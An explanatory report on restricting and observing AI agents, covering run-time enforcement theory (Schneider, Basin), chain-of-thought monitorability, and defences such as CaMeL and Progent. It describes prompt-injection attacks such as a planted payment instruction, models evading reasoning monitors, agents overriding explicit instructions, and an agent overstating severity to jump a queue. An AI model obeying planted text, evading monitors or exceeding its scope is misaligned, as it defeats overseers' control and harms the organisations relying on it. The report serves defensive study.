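# How much assurance restrictions on AI agents give when their behaviour is hard to observe

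## What restricting an agent and observing it each tell an overseer

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a task by choosing actions and taking them through tools such as a shell, a browser, a database or a payment service. The person or organisation responsible for the agent, its overseer, can limit what it may do and watch what it does. Watching is often hard because an agent can act faster than a person can read, and nobody can see directly why the model chose one action over another. Limits look attractive because they work even when the overseer can't see these things, but people disagree about how much confidence these limits justify.

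Computer security has used limits of this kind since the 1970s, under the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its job needs. With an ordinary program, the engineers who set the permissions can also read the code to see how it will use them. An agent's model generates its steps as it runs, so the engineers cannot read them in advance.

### Agents, instructions and enforced constraints

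There is no agreed definition of an agent. Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI, as quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), acknowledges this and lists common features: some independent planning, and action over several steps toward a goal set by a user. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives a test that is easier to apply, which is whether a language model decides at run time which actions to take, in what order and how many. A payroll program that runs the same steps every month fails this test, even if it moves large sums of money. Systems that pass it still vary widely, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sorts them by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

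The model itself produces only text. Software around it, called the harness, turns that text into tool calls, runs them and returns the results. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the resulting loop as gathering context, taking action and observing the outcome. A limit on the agent can be an *instruction* in the model's input, such as "do not order from new suppliers", which holds only if the model follows it. It can also be an *enforced constraint* in software outside the model, such as a payment service that rejects any payee not on an approved list, which holds whatever the model outputs. People use "guardrail" for both, and also for filters and trained dispositions, so the word alone doesn't show which kind of limit is in place. The agent's *permitted scope* is the set of actions that the enforced constraints allow.

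Many written limits on agents have no built-in control to enforce them. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined this for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads standing instructions from a text file named CLAUDE.md. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files, extracted the security rules, and checked whether Claude Code had a built-in control for each. About 4–16% of the rules had one, depending on how closely the control had to match the rule. A ban on running a single named command has a match, because a permission rule can block that command. "Never put customer secrets in logs" has none, because enforcing it requires judging what counts as a secret. The figure excludes extra checks that developers can write themselves, and the extraction caught only about two thirds of the eligible rules. The two example rules look the same in the file, and the developer gets no indication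 of which one the software will enforce.

The gap matters because models do not reliably do as they are told. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gathered 290 reports of trouble between agents and users' files, and in 56 of them the model had not followed an explicit instruction. Sometimes the instruction had dropped out of the model's context when the harness compacted a long session, which a better model alone would not fix. In *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), models picked an explicitly forbidden tool in 4–37% of adversarial cases, although the models named there are small and old. *AIRGuard* (2026) compares the two kinds of limit directly. Putting a security policy into the prompt cut the success rate of attacks from 22% to 17%. Enforcing it at run time cut the rate to 4%, but the score for preserved usefulness fell from 86% to 75%.

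Enforcing a limit also requires someone to decide what it is. The instruction "Handle my travel", an example in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), does not specify the spending ceiling, the acceptable airports or whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. Software can enforce only what someone has specified as named resources, permitted operations, and limits on value and time.

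### A purchasing agent

Suppose a company lets an agent buy its office supplies. The payment service limits the agent to 40 approved suppliers, $5,000 an order, and 20 orders a day. The company also instructs the agent to buy what the departments need at a reasonable price.

The example is invented, but *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes the same type of rule. In that paper, a "policy engine" outside the model intercepts each request before it runs. One sample rule blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. Security engineers have long used the term *reference monitor* for a component that every relevant action must pass through and that can block it. The company's payment service is a reference monitor only if the agent has no other way to pay.

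If it does fit, the overseer can work out, without knowing anything about the model, that the agent will spend at most 20 × $5,000 = $100,000 in a day. The overseer can't tell from the three numbers whether any of that money bought something the company needed.

### Five grades of observability

Observability is how far an overseer can learn what an agent did, with what effect and for what reason. It comes in grades, and a company that "monitors its agents" may have only the lowest. For the purchasing agent they are:

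1. The request for an action: the agent asks the payment service to send $4,200 to a stationery supplier.
2. The effect on systems: the money leaves the account and a delivery appears in the warehouse schedule.
3. The sequence of actions: this is the fourth order to the same supplier today, and the agent placed it just after opening an email from that supplier.
4. The model's stated reasoning: before ordering, the model wrote that prices would rise next week.
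5. The actual cause of the decision: whatever in the model's internal computation produced the order.

What an agent requests can differ from what happens on the system. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a log of tool calls may show that a script ran successfully while the operating system's log shows a process writing to a file, and an overseer can't tell from either log whether this was routine work or an attack. The paper's tool joins the two logs. In a staged attack on a coding agent, it reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model reading the joined record flagged the attack with high confidence. This single test shows that the method can work but doesn't provide a detection rate.

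*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* notes that what a step means for governance depends on what happened before it. For example, a request to pay an invoice is proper the first time but not the second, even though the two requests may be identical.

Stated reasoning, or *chain of thought*, is the text that many current models write before they act. An overseer, or more often a second model acting as monitor, can read it for signs of trouble. A model's *monitorability* is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) also expects the reasoning to be useful, because today's models need the written text as working memory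 on hard tasks. The paper warns, however, that the text is incomplete, that harmful reasoning may never appear in it, and that a clean record on tasks that need no written reasoning is not strong evidence of safety.

Their worry that this window could close has some recent support. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* says the model card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its reasoning compared with earlier models. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra adds that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. The finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. But in the same overview, OpenAI rates Astra as less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions.

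An overseer mostly cannot determine what actually caused an agent's decision. Korbak and colleagues judge that methods for reading a model's internals need further breakthroughs before they become practical tools for overseeing agents. An overseer also cannot infer the cause from a monitor's success, or infer that a monitor will succeed from knowing the cause. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show this with two experiments. In one, they interfered with the part of a model's internal activity that tracked its stated analysis of a security flaw. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 when they interfered at random, which is modest evidence that the stated analysis affected the verdict. Yet a jury of three other models, given the reasoning and the reference answer, graded the analyses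 less accurately than a rule that always gives the most common grade (0.42 against 0.53). In the other experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint, but seven different analyses failed to isolate a compact internal cause.

### Four outcomes

The purchasing agent's day can end in four ways that matter to the overseer. Here, a *violation* means that money went somewhere the constraints are meant to keep it from going. Causing a violation is called *circumvention*.

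| Outcome | Example | What the constraints do | What observation can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper conduct in scope | The agent buys chairs that a department asked for, at a fair price | Allow it | Confirms that the order met a need |
| In-scope harm | The agent places 20 orders of $4,900 for toner that nobody needs | Allow it, up to $100,000 a day | Reveals it |
| Recorded violation | Money reaches a 41st payee and the payment log shows it | Fail | Lets the overseer stop the agent and try to recover the money |
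| Unrecorded violation | Money reaches a 41st payee and the payment log shows nothing | Fail | Reveals it only through a separate source, such as the bank's statement |

As long as the constraints work, they prevent both kinds of violation. If the agent asks to pay a 41st supplier when only 40 are allowed and the service refuses, no violation has occurred, though the refusal is worth looking at. The constraints also limit how much harm the agent can do within its permissions, but they don't prevent harm below that limit. A longer list of rules would catch more, but Fred Schneider's theorem on enforceable policies shows that some requirements can't be enforced by any check that works only by watching a program run and stopping it.

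An overseer who reads only the payment log may be unable to tell three of these outcomes apart, because proper purchases, useless toner and a day with an unrecorded violation can all appear as orders under $5,000 to approved suppliers. The overseer can find the useless toner by comparing orders with stock, without any insight into the model. To find out whether the agent misread a stock report or followed a supplier's planted message, the overseer needs the sequence of actions and perhaps the agent's stated reasoning. Someone else may also hold the evidence of a violation. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an intrusion in July 2026, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents.

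How much harm an agent can do without crossing a boundary depends on the setting. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) ran pairs of simulated agents that shared a queue of security incidents, with each agent responsible for one incident. Without enforcement, agents often interfered with the other's incident, and in 29 of 120 runs the other agent missed a deadline it could have met. Kanchi then tried two checks, a fixed rule and a second model acting as judge. Both blocked all the interference, the fixed rule by design. A few agents still overstated the severity of their own incident to jump the queue, which both checks allowed, and in one run under the judge this made the other agent miss its deadline. Kanchi concludes that "a boundary that holds is not, by itself, evidence of safety". Enforcement removed nearly all the harm in this environment, but most of that harm required crossing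 a boundary, whereas spending on useless toner does not.

An agent can also disobey its instructions while staying inside its permitted scope, and this happens outside simulations. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) draws on 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its instructions covered, though the user had no ill intent. The cases come from news reports, forums and similar sources, so they do not show how common the behaviour is.

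### Assurance as a claim about a named harm

Assurance is justified confidence that a stated harm will not occur or will stay within a stated limit. That confidence must rest on evidence that others can check. "The agent is restricted" is not yet an assurance claim, because it specifies a measure but not a harm.

Restrictions can support the claim "The purchasing agent will not spend more than $100,000 in a day." An auditor would know to check whether every payment runs through the payment service, whether the agent can change the order count, and whether it also holds a company card. "The purchasing agent will not waste the company's money" has the same form, but the restrictions support it only by capping the waste at $100,000 a day. Any further support would have to come from someone comparing the orders with the company's needs.

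Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about monitoring a model's reasoning should name the property the claim is about and the evidence examined, and mark each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. This rule also works well for claims about constraints. For the purchasing agent, a company would be most tempted to assume the link "there is no other way to pay". An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that a least-privilege policy does not prove that the agent had least privilege at the time of an incident.

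### Three positions

Some people put constraints first because they think observing an agent prevents nothing. If a monitor spots a bad payment a minute late, the money is already lost, whereas a constraint would have blocked the payment without anyone having to understand the model. Google built a demonstration agent for customer refunds on this basis. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*, the design assumes that someone could manipulate or compromise the agent, and puts the safeguards outside the model. Kanchi likewise holds that enforcement must sit below the model until agents reliably stay within the scope of their tasks.

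Others put observation first, because limits don't show what an agent does within them. Díaz and colleagues note that the powers that make an agent useful also increase the damage it could do. A company that wants more from its agent will loosen the limits, and more of the possible harm will then fall within them. The Infosecurity Magazine piece says companies should show what their agents did and why, since several permitted steps can combine into an outcome that nobody intended. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, write that observability into the decisions of AI systems "may be required to safely deploy increasingly capable agents". People who hold this view can accept constraints, but they deny that constraints can provide most of the assurance.

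Practitioners do not clearly favour either restriction or observation. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance. Of these, 80.2% rated automatic blocking of agents that break policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% rated audit trails the same way.

A third group holds that restriction and observation depend on each other. Díaz and colleagues ask for both limited powers and observable actions, and they concede that fixed rules miss context, since sending an email after reading a document may be the task itself or a leak. If the purchasing agent buys useless toner at the full rate its constraints allow and nobody looks for 30 days, the company loses $3 million even though every constraint has held. The constraints limit the loss per day, but the number of days depends on how soon someone notices and stops the agent.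 Observation also depends on constraints, because a log is poor evidence if the agent can edit it or act without leaving an entry, and preventing that takes an enforced constraint.

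## Schneider's theorem on what a monitor can enforce

The reference monitor dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and asked a panel of experts what this would take. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the panel's conclusions. The panel assumed that a user might be hostile and able to run any program, so it relied for defence on the mechanism that controls what a program can access.

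### The reference monitor

Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do. The panel set three requirements:

- The monitor must check every attempt. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and need the same protection and testing as the monitor.
- It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the monitor can remove any limit.
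- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and nobody has a basis for certifying the system.

GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers, failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the operating system handled the program's reads from and writes to devices, and it mostly ran with that confinement switched off. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have helped, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Testers had also broken into it several times.

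Attack tests cannot replace a complete analysis. If testers break in, they have found a flaw, but Anderson writes that if they fail, the security of the system is unknown. By the same reasoning, we would learn less about the limits on the purchasing agent from a year without an unapproved payment than from a full analysis of the payment service.

Even a perfect reference monitor depends on things outside it. The panel assumed that the system identifies its users correctly and that someone protects the equipment and communication lines. The payment service, for example, can check that a payee is on the approved list, but it can't check whether the bank account on the list belongs to the stationery supplier.

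### What counts as a policy

Anderson's requirements describe a monitor that people can trust, but they don't specify which rules it could enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider answers this question for every mechanism that observes a system's steps and stops the system when it is about to break a policy. Reference monitors and firewalls both work this way. Such a mechanism bases its decisions only on the steps so far, without access to the system's code, its future steps, or the other things it might have done.

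Schneider represents a run of the system as a finite or endless sequence of steps. A run of the purchasing agent might begin with reading a stock report, asking for a price and ordering $4,200 of paper. A step can be as small as one memory access or as large as a whole order.

A system can produce many different runs, and a *policy* is a yes-or-no test on the whole set of them. Schneider defines policies on the whole set because some requirements concern how runs relate to one another, and a test on one run at a time could not express those requirements.

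### The argument

Call the set of possible runs Π and the policy P. The monitor applies its own test, p, to one run at a time. Schneider derives three conditions on P:

1. *The monitor judges each run separately.* P(Π) can therefore only mean that p(σ) holds for every run σ in Π.
2. *The monitor has no information about the future.* If p fails for a finite run τ, it must also fail for every continuation of τ.
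3. *The monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps.* If p fails for a run σ, there must be a number i such that p already fails for the first i steps of σ.

The condition about the future is the least obvious. Suppose the company wants every order to have a budget code but lets the agent add the code after ordering. Until the agent adds it, the run breaks the policy, though the agent can still fix this. A monitor that allows the order can't ensure that the code follows, because the agent may stop before adding it. The monitor can only guarantee compliance by blocking the order, which also blocks runs in which the agent would have added the code later. The company can avoid the problem by requiring the code before the order.

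A policy that meets all three conditions is a *safety property*. It requires that some specified bad thing never happens. If the bad thing does happen, it has happened by some finite point in the run, and nothing later can undo it. "Safety" is a technical term here, and the "bad thing" need not be harmful. Schneider's theorem is that mechanisms of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

Schneider also describes how a monitor can work when the policy is a safety property. His example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in the "no file read" state and allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the "file read" state, which has no permitted step for sending, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send. Several monitors running together enforce all their policies, so a company can write its rules separately.

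### Why the theorem gives only an upper bound

A monitor cannot enforce every safety property, because it must also be able to compute its test. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) credits this condition to Viswanathan, Kim and others. For example, a rule that an agent may never start a script that would run forever is a safety property, since starting such a script is a definite bad step. But no program can work out for every possible script whether it will finish, so no monitor can apply the rule exactly. A monitor could apply a stricter rule, such as allowing only scripts from a tested list, but this would block many harmless scripts.

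Memory also limits what a monitor can enforce in principle. Schneider's example is a rule that a number must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, which needs storage that grows without end. He did not expect this to matter in practice, because the policies that real systems enforce need little memory.

### Limits on orders

"No order above $5,000" is the easiest of the purchasing agent's rules to enforce. A violation is a single step, and the payment service can read the amount before sending any money.

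The agent could still buy $12,000 worth of chairs in three orders of $4,000. To ban this, the company has to define what splitting an order means. It might say that orders to one supplier for the same kind of item may not total more than $5,000 in any seven days. The payment service would then store the last week's orders, at most 7 × 20 = 140 of them, and refuse any order that would push a total over the limit. This rule is also a safety property, because any violation happens at a specific order, the one that takes the total over the limit.

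The new rule also reduces in-scope harm. The agent could previously spend $700,000 on unneeded toner in a week, but now it can spend at most $5,000 with each of the 40 suppliers, or $200,000 in total. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of run-time enforcement for agents that use tools, analyses monitors that keep separate counters of this kind.

If the company runs two purchasing agents, both could order chairs for $4,000 without either agent's own history showing a problem. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* handles such cases with a ledger that the checks on all agents share. The paper also notes that some checks need no history. For example, software can confirm once, at the start of a task, that nobody has altered the agent's definition.

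### Paying every invoice

The company may also want every valid invoice to be paid eventually. However long an invoice has been waiting, the agent could still pay it tomorrow, so no finite part of the run proves a violation. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a *liveness property*, which means that something good must happen eventually and that any finite run can still be continued in a way that satisfies it.

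Stopping the agent would make things worse, since a stopped agent pays nothing. Schneider gives a similar example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except provide the service, but the seller can then do nothing. Likewise, the payment service could block every action except paying an outstanding invoice, and the agent might still not pay it.

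Ligatti and colleagues study monitors that can suppress or insert actions as well as halt a program. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had gone through, then release them once the series complies with the policy. Databases handle transactions in a similar way. If the agent may add a budget code after ordering, the monitor can hold the order until the code arrives and then send both.

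These monitors can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. One example is a policy that any run in which the program acts must eventually include an audit. The monitor enforces it by withholding the program's actions until the audit takes place. With one rare exception, this general method works when an endless run is acceptable if and only if it keeps reaching points at which the whole run so far complies. The monitor can release the withheld actions at each of these points.

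Paying invoices doesn't fit this pattern. If new invoices arrive every day, a company that eventually pays every invoice may still always have one outstanding, so the run never reaches a point at which all the invoices so far are paid. Ligatti and colleagues give the equivalent example of a program that must eventually close everything it opens but always has something open.

In practice, the payment service could pay any valid invoice that is 20 days old. Ligatti and colleagues would not count this as enforcing the original policy, because they require a monitor to leave compliant runs unchanged, and the agent might have paid on day 25. The company would probably not mind, but its assurance would then come from an ordinary bill-paying program and from having money in the account, rather than from a limit on the agent.

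Holding actions back also has practical limits. A monitor can't hold back an email and report it as sent if the agent needs the reply to continue. If the purchasing agent has to wait for a supplier to confirm a delivery date, the order must first reach the supplier, and after that the monitor can't suppress it.

### Deadlines and other events a monitor cannot prevent

A deadline turns the invoice rule into a safety property. If the company requires payment within 30 days, an invoice still unpaid on day 31 violates the rule, and paying it later can't undo the violation. A monitor that can only halt the agent still can't enforce the rule, because the deadline will pass even if the agent is halted. Schneider noticed this problem for guarantees of access within a fixed number of seconds.

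Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), build it into the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- After a failed login, nobody may log in for three units of time. The monitor can't prevent the failure or affect the clock, but it can block the next login, so it can enforce the rule.
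- Every request must lead to a delivery within three units of time. Here the clock itself completes the violation, and the monitor can only record it.

Their theorem identifies exactly which policies a monitor can enforce by halting a system, whereas Schneider's gives only an upper bound. Such a monitor can enforce a policy if and only if three conditions hold. First, every violation must become irreversible at a step the monitor can prevent. Second, a program must be able to decide whether any given finite run can still be extended into an acceptable one. Third, the policy must allow the run in which nothing has happened yet.

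Suppose the company's employees also buy office supplies with company cards, and the payment service is notified of each card purchase afterwards. The service can't enforce a rule that total spending stays under $150,000 a month, because an employee's purchase may break the rule before the service learns of it. It can enforce a rule that the agent places no order that would bring the service's recorded total to $150,000 or more. The two rules sound alike, so a company that wrote down the first could easily believe that the service can enforce it as it can the second.

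Basin and colleagues show that a program can decide whether a monitor could enforce a policy if the policy is written as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states. They also describe how to build the monitor. Deciding whether a policy is enforceable can take a great deal of computation in the worst case. No program can decide this for every policy in a richer class, where the machine also has an unlimited stack of memory.

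### Ignoring advertising

Suppose two suppliers offer the same paper at the same price, and the company has a rule that their advertising must not affect which one the agent chooses. The agent receives an advertisement by email from one of them and orders from that supplier. The record of this run can't show whether the agent broke the rule, because that depends on what it would have done in a different run, without the advertisement.

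Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a general theory of such requirements. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all of its runs are in the set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by the set of runs it can produce, so it can express requirements that relate one run to another. Their main example is *noninterference*, which requires that commands from high-clearance users have no effect on what low-clearance users observe. In one version, for every run there must be another without the high-clearance commands in which low-clearance users observe the same thing. The company's rule has the same form, with advertisements in place of the high-clearance commands and orders in place of the observations.

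A requirement that the average response time be under one second is an ordinary property if it applies to each run separately, but a hyperproperty if it applies to the average over all runs, because whether a slow run is acceptable then depends on how fast the others are.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies Schneider's theorem to language-model agents. It concludes that agent guardrails are execution monitors in Schneider's sense, and that they can't enforce requirements about purpose that relate several runs. It counts several recent defences as execution monitors, including ones that check whether each action fits the user's task.

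Testing can partly solve this problem. The company could run a copy of the agent on the same inbox with the advertisements removed and compare the orders. If the agent always gives the same output for the same input, one pair of runs can prove a violation. Many agents behave partly at random, so the company would instead have to compare how often the agent picks each supplier over many runs. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) develops monitors that build comparison runs using functions supplied in advance. These monitors can check a wider range of hyperproperties than monitors limited to observed runs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) concludes that evidence from one run of a system whose workings are unknown generally can't establish a claim that relates several runs, though knowledge of the system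 can sometimes remove this limit.

The company could also replace its rule with a stricter one. Schneider notes that mechanisms which claim to prevent information flow actually enforce a different policy that rules it out. The payment service could require the agent to alternate between equally good suppliers, which it can check from the order history. Advertising would then not influence which of the two gets the order, although it might still influence how much the agent buys. But the agent could no longer prefer one supplier for a good reason the company had not anticipated, such as a recent run of late deliveries by the other.

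### What the checkpoint has to observe

These proofs don't depend on why the system acts as it does, so they apply equally to a hostile user, a faulty payroll program and a language model. If the payment service receives the true amount of every order, and the agent has no other way to pay, the $5,000 limit holds whatever the agent's reasons. This is the strongest theoretical argument for putting constraints first when an agent's reasons are hard to observe.

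The monitor still has to observe the relevant events. Schneider points out that a ban on sending messages works only if the definition of "send" covers every way to send one, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The definition of an "order" has the same problem. If the agent signs up for a paper delivery at $400 a month for three years, it commits the company to $14,400, but the payment service may receive only a request for $400. To enforce the ban on splitting orders, the service must also be able to identify which items are of the same kind. If the agent fills in the item category itself, the check depends on information that the agent controls.

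In terms of the five grades of observability, enforcing the spending rules requires reliable information about requests and effects, and sometimes about the sequence of actions. It does not require the model's stated reasoning or the actual cause of its decision. A rule that forbids the agent to choose a supplier in return for a favour is different, because it concerns the agent's reason. A monitor could halt the agent whenever its written reasoning mentions a favour, but this would only enforce a rule about the text, because the agent could still act for that reason without writing it down.

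Schneider notes that a program needs no monitor if someone can prove from its code that it will always comply, and for some policies a compiler can produce the proof automatically. This option exists for ordinary software but mostly not for agents, because nobody can read their steps in advance.

### Sorting governance rules into controls

Companies usually begin with standards and internal policies whose goals, such as accountability, fairness or appropriate access, are less exact than Schneider's rules. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, draws on Schneider's work to propose a method for deciding which of these goals software can enforce while an agent runs, and where to handle the others.

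The user of the method first extracts a goal and writes it as a control with seven parts: who acts, the type of action, the resource affected, the condition, the decision, the evidence to keep, and the person or department responsible. For the rule that only approved suppliers may receive orders, the purchasing agent acts, the action is creating an order, and the resource is the supplier's record. The condition is that the supplier is on the approved list. The decision is to allow or refuse the order, the evidence is a signed record of the decision, and the purchasing department is responsible.

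Next the user judges how well the control suits enforcement at run time. A control suits it well if the software can observe what it needs before the action, the rule is precise and needs little human judgment, and the records will clearly show what happened. The case for run-time enforcement is stronger if the harm would be hard to undo. The user then assigns the control to one or more layers: the statement of goals and responsibilities, the design of the system, checks at run time, or later audit. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person.

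Koch applies the method to an invented purchasing agent much like the one here:

| Requirement | Suitability for run-time enforcement | Where Koch mainly places it |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved suppliers receive orders | High | Design of the supplier directory, and a check before each order |
| A person approves purchases above €5,000 | High | Approval step at run time |
| The agent can reach only the systems it needs for purchasing | High to medium | Limited credentials, and checks on particular tools and actions |
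| Supplier ranking is fair, explainable and open to challenge | Low | Design of the ranking, audits, and human review of exceptions |
| The company can attribute and replay every action that changes something | Medium to high | Logging at run time, then storage and review |

Koch gives supplier ranking a low rating because "fair" is too open-ended for a fixed check. A more precise definition would not necessarily solve the problem. For example, "does not depend on advertising" is quite precise, but no monitor that observes a single run can enforce it. A company that keeps refining the wording of such a rule may never get one that its payment service can apply. It would do better to change the design or test the agent on paired inboxes.

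Koch's criteria also cover considerations that the theorems leave out, such as cost and system design. A monitor may be able to block an order that the company could return for a full refund, but the delay and false alarms may cost the company more than correcting the occasional mistake afterwards. A list of approved suppliers is much easier to enforce if the agent has only purchasing tools and limited credentials.

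Koch describes the work as a position paper and has not tested the method on deployed agents, so nobody knows yet whether two teams using it would sort the same rules in the same way, or whether the sorting reduces harm. One test Koch proposes is whether the final control keeps the meaning of the original goal. A company that starts with "do not waste money" and ends with "no order above $5,000" would fail that test, even if its payment service enforced the limit perfectly.

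## Agent designs that route every action through a checkpoint

Since 2025, several research groups have designed agents around checkpoints like the company's payment service, which limits the purchasing agent's orders whatever the agent's reasons for placing them. Most of these groups want to stop *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text in an email, web page or file and the model follows it as if the user had written it. For example, a supplier might hide a line in a price quote that tells the agent to pay a deposit into a new account. Training can make a model less likely to follow such a line, but the company would still be relying on the model to ignore it.

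### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a design called CaMeL in 2025. It builds on a pattern that the software developer Simon Willison proposed in April 2023, which divides the work between two language models. The *privileged* model can use tools but never reads untrusted content, which is handled by a *quarantined* model that has no tools.

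Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL connects the two models. Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent to order ten boxes of paper at the price in the stationery supplier's latest quote:

1. The privileged model receives the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the supplier's latest email, extracts the price and orders ten boxes at that price.
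2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes every tool call itself.
3. At the extraction step, the interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as the value of a variable, "price".
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the company's policy for that tool, which either allows or denies the call.

The planted line about a deposit reaches only the quarantined model. It may well change that model's answer, but the interpreter treats the answer as a price and never as an instruction, so the attacker can't add a deposit step to the program and can only make the price wrong.

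Wrong values can still do damage. If the program had taken the supplier's bank account number from the email, the attacker could have redirected the payment without changing any of the program's steps. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The policy in step 4 receives these labels along with the call's arguments, so the company could refuse any payment to an account number that came from an email. An ordinary payment service can't apply this rule, because an account number looks the same whether it came from the supplier directory or from an attacker.

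*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs for agents of this type. For one labelled plan, it proves that no forbidden message gets out whatever the quarantined model does. The result doesn't require anyone to understand or trust that model. The case for constraints is about as strong here as it gets, because the assurance comes entirely from software that people can read.

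The design can also help with the rule that advertising must not influence the choice of supplier, which no monitor watching a single run can enforce. If the privileged model picks the supplier before the agent opens the inbox, an advertisement there can't affect the choice. But the agent also can't consider a better offer in the same inbox.

CaMeL assumes that the user's request and the output of certain tools are trustworthy. It does not ensure that the plan is good. If an employee asks for toner that nobody needs, or the privileged model misreads a request for two boxes as twenty, the interpreter will place the order as long as the policy allows it.

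### Gaps in the labels and the cost of the checks

Labels are easy to track when a program copies a value from one place to another. But a program can also reveal a value through which actions it takes. If the agent emails a supplier only when the remaining budget is above $50,000, the supplier learns something about the budget even if the email doesn't mention it.

CaMeL catches simple cases like this one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two leaks that it misses, one through a step that the program skips and the other through code around the interpreter, where CaMeL does not track labels. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds that labels which follow data but ignore the program's choices are not enough for every plan. Garby and colleagues also point out that CaMeL has no general proof that its tracking is sound, which its designers named as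 important future work.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language to supply such a proof. Every value carries a label, and every step of a program passes the labels on. They gave a machine-checked proof that the language guarantees a form of noninterference for secret and untrusted inputs. The guarantee doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes. A program can also explicitly mark an untrusted value as trusted, and an auditor can find each place where this happens.

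Checks also make an agent less useful. A policy that blocks account numbers taken from emails will stop the deposit fraud, but it will also block a genuine invoice from a new supplier. Researchers often measure this loss with AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, some of which contain planted instructions. On the banking tasks, Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness. Their own agent, with its checks always on, was about as useful as CaMeL with the checks off, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. The comparison covers a single set of tasks and comes from the people who built the competing system, but it suggests that much of the loss came from how CaMeL and its policies were written, and that label checks need not always reduce usefulness this much.

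A plan written as a program lists the agent's steps in advance, so it also allows Schneider's alternative to a monitor, which is to prove from the code that the program will comply. CaMeLoT does this by turning the plan into a finite-state machine and running a model checker, a program that examines every path through the machine, before the agent makes any tool call.

In one of CaMeLoT's examples, a security team wants every incident ticket to be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. A monitor that can only stop the agent can't enforce this rule, because stopping the agent leaves the ticket open. CaMeLoT can reject a plan in which some path never deals with the ticket, and it gives that path to the privileged model so that the model can repair the plan. The check assumes that loops can run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It also covers only the plan itself,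 so a ticket may stay open even if every path includes a step to resolve or escalate it, for example because the ticketing system is down when the agent reaches that step.

### Progent: rules that can change during a task

Some tasks cannot be planned from the request alone. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to do what a colleague's email asks. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack. Nobody can know that the agent will need to read other emails and post to Slack until it opens that email.

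Progent places a policy between the agent and its tools without changing the agent's design. The policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments. For the purchasing agent, one rule might allow an order when the supplier is on the approved list and the amount is at most $5,000. When the agent makes a call, Progent checks the rules that forbid calls to that tool, then the rules that allow them, and blocks the call if no rule applies. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an error message and can try something else.

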